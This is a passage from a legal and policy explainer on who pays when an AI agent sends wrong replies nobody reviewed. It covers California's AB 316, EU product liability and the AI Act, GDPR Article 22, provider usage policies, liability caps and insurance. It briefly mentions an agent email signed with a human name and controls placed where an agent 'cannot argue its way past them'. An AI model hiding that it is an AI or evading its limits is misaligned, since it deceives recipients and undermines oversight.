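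### Later AI firms

The regulator has since authorised another AI firm, LawFairy. A spokesperson told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that it did so "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate". No client complaint or disciplinary finding against Garfield appears to be public. That is mildly reassuring after about 600 claims, but a debtor who paid a wrong demand would probably not have complained.

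## Liability and oversight statutes in California and the European Union

Under Garfield's licence, named solicitors are responsible for its letters. Most AI services that reply to outside requests need no licence, so a person harmed by a wrong reply has to rely on general statutes, which protect people much better against injury than against financial loss.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer everyday questions emailed by customers in California and the European Union, with no human review. A freelancer asks when her tax return is due. The agent gives a date a month too late, and she pays €2,000 in penalties and interest. A man with arthritis asks how often to take his methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week. The agent tells him to take it daily, and he ends up in hospital.

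### California's ban on blaming the AI

Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added a rule to California's Civil Code limiting how defendants can respond to lawsuits over harm from AI. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The model provider developed the AI and the operator used it, so neither can use this defence.

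*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases where AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the rule covers every kind of harm, including a tax penalty.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* reports that some AI developers have tried this defence, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban may change few outcomes, since a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada about its chatbot without any such statute. Claimants probably benefit mainly because they no longer have to spend time and money answering the defence.

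### What the two customers would still have to prove

AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, starts from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Both customers would have to prove that the company owed them such care, failed to take it, and caused their loss as a result. The patient could argue that a careful operator would have had its agent escalate questions about doses, and the freelancer could argue that it would have had the agent check every date against the official tax calendar.

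The freelancer may also fail in a claim for ordinary negligence, because California courts generally do not award purely financial losses for it unless the two sides had a special relationship. She could claim negligent misrepresentation instead, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, but she would have to show that she was justified in relying on the reply. The patient can claim for his injury under ordinary negligence.

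The legislature clarified in amendments of September 2025 that the company keeps its other defences. The company may present evidence about causation, for example that the patient had read the correct dose on his medicine's label. It may also argue that "any other person or entity", such as the model provider or the patient, was partly at fault. An AI system is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so the company could not assign it a share of the blame.

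The company may also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. This would bring back much of the defence that AB 316 excludes, because a lawyer who cannot argue that the AI caused the harm on its own can still argue that no careful operator would have expected the sentence it wrote. As with Matthias's responsibility gap, this is a better excuse for the particular sentence than for the decision to send replies unread. When deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, California courts usually ask whether it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, which favours both customers.

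### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American contract law covered unattended machines long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages "without review or action by an individual". The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

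Section 14 lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as someone who clicks a button knowing it will complete a purchase. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw in their comments that agents might one day act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

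A company may therefore have to honour a discount that its agent emails to a customer, even if no employee approved the offer. But section 14 removes only the objection that no human agreed, so the customer must still have good reason to read the email as an offer. The ¥100,000 promise in Hangzhou might fail on that ground in an American court too.

The act protects customers who make mistakes more than it protects operators whose agents make them. Under section 10, a person who mistakenly orders a hundred items instead of ten can cancel if the agent gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she has not benefited from the goods. An operator whose agent quotes the wrong price has no such right under that section and must rely on the general law of mistake.

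Neither the tax reply nor the dose reply offers a contract, so section 14 does not turn either into a promise. The section could still help the freelancer if she paid for the service, because she would have a contract with the company even though she had dealt only with its agent. She could sue if the company had promised accurate answers, though the contract might also contain a disclaimer.

### Software as a product in the European Union

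In the EU, a claimant may not need to prove that anyone was careless, because the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

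However, an answering service may not stay under the old rules. If an update or the system's own learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats it as new from the date of the change. Replacing the language model could count as a substantial modification if it created a hazard that the original risk assessment had not foreseen.

The new directive classifies software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But it does not apply to services as such, and it does not count information, such as the content of e-books, as a product. A company whose AI system sends wrong answers could claim both exceptions.

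### Whether a wrong dose is a defect or just information

The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2021 under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper, Krone, had printed a health column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to relieve rheumatic pain, when the author had meant minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its inaccuracy was unrelated to the printed paper.

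The company would argue that its email is like the column. The patient could reply that Krone's printing press had worked properly, whereas the company's software wrote the wrong dose itself, so the email resulted from a defect in the software. The new directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution", and according to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

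The patient seems to have the better argument if the agent combined correct sources into a false instruction. If it accurately copied a misprint from a medical website, the situation is closer to the horseradish case. No court appears to have ruled on this under the new directive, so the patient's claim is promising but uncertain.

### Which losses count

The freelancer's claim fails even if the software was defective, because the directive covers only death or personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss. The table below applies these rules to losses that a defective AI service might cause.

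| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a late tax return | No |
| Hospital bills after a wrong dose | Yes |
| Earnings lost because of the injury | Yes |
| Pain and suffering from the injury | If national law compensates for it |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
| Client files that an agent deletes | No, because the owner uses them for work |
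| Private emails that an agent leaks | No, though data protection law may help |

The third row shows that recovery of lost income depends on whether an injury caused the loss. If the patient is injured, misses two weeks of work and loses €2,000, he can recover the money. The freelancer lost the same amount through the same kind of error, but she was not injured. One reason for such distinctions is that a single false statement can cost many people money. A wrong tax date could reach thousands of freelancers, and a company liable to all of them without fault might stop answering tax questions. The same argument applies to information about doses, but the EU decided that safety mattered more in that case.

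### Who can be sued, and with what evidence

Under the directive, the patient does not have to establish who was most at fault, the question that divided opinion about the agent Ash. He can sue the company that offers the mailbox under its own name, because anyone who presents itself as the manufacturer counts as one. If the language model was defective, he can also sue its provider as the maker of a component. Either would owe him the full amount, and they could then argue about their shares. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim against its importer or authorised representative. A distributor can become liable if he asks it to identify one of these companies and it does not do so within a month.

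The model provider has a defence if the fault lay in the operator's design or instructions, for example if the operator's own files confused daily with weekly doses. A developer that releases free, open-source software outside any commercial activity is not liable, but a company that builds that software into a commercial product is. The water-filter charity might argue that its free mailbox isn't a commercial activity either. Whether this argument would succeed is uncertain, because the directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge.

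The patient would know little about how the agent worked, but once he has made his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

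A company cannot limit this liability to the patient by contract, so a cap on damages like Doctronic's would have no effect on the patient's claim. Warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may reduce the award if the patient was partly to blame, for example by ignoring the dose on the label. The company could avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That would be hard for a language model, since developers have known for years that such models make things up.

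### The risk of late national laws

A directive takes effect through national law, and EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt the new rules. A&O Shearman's *Germany* reports that the German parliament first debated its bill in March 2026 and planned to meet the deadline. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were not making progress. A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally could not enforce the directive directly against a private company, but could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

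### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The freelancer has to rely on older national rules, which differ widely. French law allows claims for any kind of damage caused by someone's fault. The main German rule on negligence does not cover purely financial losses. The German Civil Code adds that a person who gives advice owes no compensation for it unless a contract, a civil wrong or another legal rule makes them liable. A freelancer in Germany who had paid for her answer could sue for breach of contract. If the mailbox was free, she would first have to show that a contract existed.

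In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which a claimant must prove fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

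The withdrawn proposal would have given the freelancer only limited help. A tax mailbox is not a high-risk system, so she would have had no right to evidence, and the presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. She would still have needed a national law that compensates for financial loss. The proposal could have helped a French claimant prove her case, but a German claimant who had not paid for the answer would probably have lost anyway. The larger gap is that no EU rule gives a person a general right to compensation when a careless AI answer costs her money.

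### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, aims to prevent harm, and authorities enforce it with fines. Its human oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used for decisions on jobs, education and credit, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary mailbox for tax questions is not among them.

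The methotrexate reply is harder to classify. If the company offers its agent as a tool for working out doses, the software probably counts as a medical device, which makes it high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. If the company offers a general question service and a patient asks about a dose, the agent is probably not high-risk. An agent giving the same reply can therefore be classified differently, depending largely on what the company says its product is for.

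Even for high-risk systems, the law does not generally require a person to read each output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the operator must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The charity's junior employee would hardly meet that standard. The act comes closest to requiring review when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must generally confirm such a match before anyone acts on it.

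These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses such as credit and employment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. They generally do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The Commission can also relax some duties for regulated products where other EU law already gives equal protection.

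The delay also affects compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court must presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury. The patient cannot use a breach of the AI Act's oversight duties to trigger this presumption until those duties take effect, but he can still rely on other safety rules, including those for medical devices.

### The duty to disclose an AI

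Article 50 of the AI Act does apply to AI systems that answer ordinary mailboxes. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. The European Commission lists this among the duties that apply from that date, and the postponement did not change it. Providers with older systems received four extra months to meet a different duty, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

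Less than two weeks before that date, the Commission published the final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). In an example similar to the mailbox, an email that an AI agent writes to a person should carry an AI notice at the top, according to the trade site emailexpert. Sam's email at Cursor would not have met this standard, and the email to Rob Pike had its notice at the bottom. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that the draft guidelines also covered agents that contact third parties on someone else's behalf. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape enforcement by national authorities, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

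With such a notice, both customers would have known that an AI had answered them. The freelancer might have checked the date with the tax office. If she hadn't, the notice could have hurt her case, because the company could argue that she should not have relied on the reply. That argument would be weaker against the patient, since a warning does not excuse a defective product.

Article 50 also requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A tax office that posts AI-written guidance on its website could omit the label if an editor had checked the text and taken responsibility for it. The exception covers only published text, so a company cannot use it for private replies.

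### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU rule that comes closest to requiring human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act and has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing an online loan application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

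In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

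Under this reasoning, a supplier cannot avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. An AI service that tells landlords whether an applicant is likely to pay could be in SCHUFA's position if landlords nearly always follow its answer. Merely having an employee approve each answer would not necessarily take the service outside Article 22, because regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

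Neither wrong reply fits this rule well. The agent told the freelancer a date that applies to everyone in her position, and she decided when to file. The methotrexate reply affected the patient's health, but he asked for advice and chose to follow it. If the agent had refused the freelancer a refund, or decided whether to renew the patient's prescription as Doctronic's does in Utah, Article 22 would probably apply. A person harmed by a breach of the GDPR can also claim for purely financial losses, so the freelancer would be better protected against an unlawful automated decision than against a wrong date.

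### When ordinary care could require a reader

None of these statutes requires a person to read an ordinary reply before it goes out. The general duty of care might still require it for some replies, because a court can find that a careful operator would have had somebody read them.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed an influential test under which a defendant is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose human review stops 18 errors in every 1,000 replies, as in the charity's example, and costs €2 a reply. If one wrong tax reply in fifty leads to a €2,000 loss, reviewing a tax reply prevents an expected loss of €0.72, which is less than the review costs. If one wrong dose reply in fifty leads to an injury worth €200,000, reviewing a dose reply prevents an expected loss of €72, which is more than the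 review costs.

These figures are invented, and courts rarely calculate so exactly. The figures also leave out every precaution except reading the replies. The company could automatically check tax dates against the official calendar for far less than €2 a reply, and a court might well call it careless for not doing so. For doses, the agent could decline to answer and refer patients to a pharmacist, which would cost less than reading the replies and prevent more injuries.

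## What model suppliers and insurers ask of the operator

An operator's contract with its model provider sometimes requires a person to read a reply before it goes out, even where no statute does. The same contract can leave the operator to pay for nearly all the harm a wrong reply causes. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding such harm from ordinary business policies.

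### Which replies a person must read

Of the three large providers, Anthropic has the strictest rule. Under its *Usage Policy*, an operator that uses Claude to advise an individual in a high-risk area must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the advice before the individual receives it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the advice. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy.

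The policy lists eleven high-risk areas. Those in law, medicine and personal finance cover advice to individuals. The others mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, hire an applicant or pay a benefit.

General information is exempt from review, so an agent may explain that arthritis patients normally take methotrexate once a week, but it may not tell a particular patient what dose to take. Operators will find this rule hard to follow because people usually ask about themselves. The man with arthritis asked how often to take his own methotrexate, so the agent would have had to either give him only general information or escalate the question.

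Anthropic also exempts some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment still needs review. This distinction is sensible because a mistaken payment costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal harms the claimant.

The nursery school's question about the F20 is outside all eleven areas because advice on a water filter is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment. The charity could therefore have sent its false answer without anyone reading it first and still complied with the review rule, even though children then drank the water.

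For some services, however, the policy is stricter than the law. The Court of Appeal's ruling in *Mazur* may allow Philip Young to check only a sample of Garfield's documents. But if Garfield ran on Claude, the policy would require a qualified person to review every legal document it prepared for an individual to sign or file. In Doctronic's second phase, physicians check renewals only afterwards, which would probably break the same rule even though the state permits it.

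OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI does not define appropriate involvement, so it might be enough for a pharmacist to write the agent's instructions and check a sample of its answers. The rule depends on local licensing law, so an operator may need a professional for tax advice in one country but not in another.

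The other rule forbids automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It covers steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires less. It forbids automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm individual rights in areas such as healthcare and finance. Supervision may involve much less than reading each decision, and a wrong answer to a question may not count as a decision. Google may also make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

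On a plain reading, the policies would treat five unattended replies as follows.

| Reply sent without review | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The F20 removes lead | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| How patients normally take methotrexate | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| What dose this patient should take | Forbidden | Forbidden unless a licensed professional is otherwise involved | Probably allowed |
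| Refusal of an insurance claim | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless a person supervises |
| Full payment of an insurance claim | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed |

### Telling people that an AI wrote the reply

Anthropic requires operators to disclose that consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that communicate directly with outsiders, are AI. The disclosure must appear at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. This applies to harmless topics too, so the charity would need a notice on its emails about filters. The operator must also tell anyone who receives high-risk advice that AI helped produce it, even if a professional has reviewed it. The operator does not have to name the model in either case.

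OpenAI's usage policies have no general disclosure rule of this kind, though they forbid deceit and impersonation. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do require customers who use its tool for creating synthetic voices to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Google forbids deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created AI content.

Sam's email to Cursor's customer would have broken Anthropic's current rule if Sam had run on Claude. It would also have broken Google's rule if signing with a human first name counts as a deceptive claim. These differences matter less in the EU, where the AI Act requires disclosure whichever model the operator uses.

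### Changes since 2025 and the lack of visible enforcement

An older Anthropic policy already required a qualified professional to review content for high-risk uses before consumers saw it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses.

Anthropic announced the current policy on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). The policy no longer contains the general exemption for dealings between businesses. The test is now whether the AI advises or helps decide about a particular individual. A company selling employers a tool that ranks job applicants could have argued in 2025 that it dealt only with businesses, but the policy now lists ranking applicants as high-risk. Anthropic called the change a clarification in a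 statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*.

OpenAI also widened its rule. Its November 2025 *Usage policies* forbade automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The 2026 version refers to "actions" and includes transactions and submissions, so it more clearly covers an agent filing a form with an authority. The 2025 rule on professional advice resembled Anthropic's, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. As of August 2026, Google was still using its December 2024 policy.

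Providers watch for misuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes automated systems and human review, and Anthropic can warn customers, slow their access or end it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking four accounts whose users had prepared material for Russian state media, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. But there appears to be no public case of a provider cutting off an operator because nobody had read its agent's advice.

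Such a breach is hard to detect because a provider can recognise propaganda or malicious code in its model's output, but cannot see whether somebody read a draft before sending it. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use, so Anthropic could ask the operator, but it would largely have to rely on the answer. Marks & Clerk ask whether contract terms are enough or whether governments need to regulate and enforce such rules.

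### How the terms pass losses to the operator

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic does not guarantee that outputs are accurate. The customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before sharing it. The customer must also warn its users to check factual claims independently. OpenAI's general Terms of Use similarly require those who accept them to evaluate outputs. OpenAI makes users of its agent features responsible for what the agents do and send, and for oversight suited to the possible consequences.

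Anthropic also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The limit covers negligence and product liability as far as the law allows.

Suppose the charity uses Claude and pays five cents for each question its agent answers. Two hundred questions a week cost it €520 a year. The nursery school has to replace its filters and pay for water and blood tests, and a court orders the charity to pay €30,000. The charity then tries to recover the money from Anthropic because the model confused the F20 with the F200.

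The charity would first have to overcome the disclaimer of accuracy and the exclusion of indirect losses. Even if it did, it could recover at most €520 and would bear the other €29,480 of the loss. If the charity were in the EU, it would also have to bring its claim before an arbitrator in Dublin, which could easily cost more than €520.

Tying the cap to fees also means that when a provider halves its prices, an operator with the same usage has half as much protection, even though a wrong answer does no less harm.

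The nursery has not signed these terms, so the cap does not limit what it could claim from Anthropic directly. The contract also contains *indemnities*, which are promises by one side to cover claims against the other. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that its service or outputs infringe intellectual property, and to pay the resulting judgments, but this indemnity does not cover wrong answers. OpenAI offers business customers similar protection, with exceptions such as when the customer ignored its safety features or altered the output.

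In return, the customer promises to cover claims against Anthropic that relate to data the customer or its users supplied, or to use that violates the usage policy. This promise has some exceptions, including for Anthropic's own violations of law. The cap does not apply to it. If an operator sends an unreviewed dose and the injured patient wins €200,000 from Anthropic, the operator may owe Anthropic the whole sum, however little it paid in fees. Anthropic might make a similar claim against the charity, because the charity supplied the badly labelled F200 report.

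The review rule may therefore matter most after someone has been harmed. A model provider that never noticed that the review was missing has a strong reason to check for it when a patient sues.

### Exclusions and insurance for AI

Insurance could cover what the cap leaves unpaid. American businesses commonly buy *general liability* insurance, which pays for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, including defamation. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to their policies. One version removes cover for all of these harms when they arise from generative AI, and another removes it only for defamation and the harms grouped with it.

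The broader exclusion would leave an American operator without general liability cover for the methotrexate patient's injury, and either exclusion would leave it without that cover for a claim like the one the Munich publishers brought against Google. General liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses such as the freelancer's tax penalty. Operators usually need professional liability insurance for those, and should check whether that policy has its own AI exclusion.

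These exclusions depend on whether generative AI gave rise to the harm, so having a person approve each reply would probably not restore the cover. They give operators a reason to use less AI or buy separate insurance, but little reason to review replies.

Armilla, a Canadian company, has sold standalone AI insurance through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, since May 2025. It assesses a system before insuring it. As first offered, the insurance was meant to pay when a system performed worse than expected, so a single mistake was not enough. If the charity's agent gave wrong answers 3 percent of the time when Armilla assessed it, the email about the F20 would be an expected error and the charity would bear the loss. Such a policy is more useful if a model update raises the error rate to 10 percent.

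An insurer cannot recognise a decline in the system's performance without knowing how well it worked before. The operator therefore needs a measured error rate, a record of which model it used and when, and a log of the answers. The charity has the log but has never measured its error rate. To do so, its staff would have to read a sample of past replies, so this kind of insurance encourages checking some replies after they are sent more than reviewing them beforehand. The insurance is also voluntary, unlike the insurance that English solicitors must carry.

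### A vendor's advice on sending without review

Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, advises customers to send email without human review only for narrow, low-stakes messages, such as order confirmations and routine status updates, and not for anything that commits a company to money, contracts or legal positions. Nylas gives no data to support these limits, but it profits from automated email, so its caution does not serve an obvious sales interest.

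Nylas advises customers to have the agent write only drafts for at least fourteen days before it sends messages that no person has read. If the agent would have sent even one wrong message in that time, Nylas considers it unready. The customer should then test the agent on at least 100 real messages, comparing what it would have sent with what a person would have approved. On the first day of real sending, the agent should send at most five messages an hour.

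The fourteen-day test is demanding for a busy mailbox. The charity would receive about 400 questions, and an agent that is wrong 3 percent of the time would make about twelve errors. Even if the reviewers noticed only a third of the errors, the agent would have a 2 percent chance of appearing faultless. With 100 messages and the same reviewers, that chance rises to 37 percent, so the shorter comparison is weak evidence by itself.

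Nylas also recommends five controls outside the model, where the agent cannot argue its way past them:

- a limit on sending, initially 50 messages an hour and 200 a day;
- a list of approved recipients;
- a safeguard against sending the same reply twice;
- a permanent log that includes blocked messages;
- a switch that stops sending within seconds.

The recipient list would have prevented AI Village's email to Rob Pike, but it does not suit a public mailbox, which exists to answer strangers. None of the five controls would have stopped the email about the F20, because the agent sent it once, at a normal pace, to someone who had asked for it.

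### Whether the operator has a reason to pay for review

Making the operator bear the loss can encourage review. In the charity's example, full review took 3.7 hours for each error it prevented, which cost about €93 at €25 an hour. If the charity bears the whole of each €30,000 loss, review pays for itself when at least one in about 320 wrong answers leads to such a loss. If the charity and Anthropic split each loss equally, review pays for itself for the charity only when at least one in about 160 does.

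The operator can reasonably bear much of the loss, since it chose to send replies without anyone reading them. But a liability cap of €520 gives the provider almost no contractual reason to make its model more accurate. The provider still has commercial reasons to do so, because customers compare models and may leave an unreliable one.

The calculation also counts only losses that somebody makes the operator pay. Most people who receive a wrong answer may never discover the error, and few will sue over a small sum. An operator can reduce its costs further by adding a disclaimer, as Doctronic did, which is much cheaper than thirteen hours of reading a week. Contract terms and prices give the operator a reason to review replies mainly where one error can lead to a large claim and the provider's policy expressly requires a human to read them. For most other replies, they mostly determine who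 pays for an error.

A bank that spends millions on a model may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but the charity accepted standard terms online and probably cannot. The nursery's manager had no say in those terms. If the charity has neither insurance nor €29,480 to spare, the nursery will bear much of the loss, even if it wins in court.
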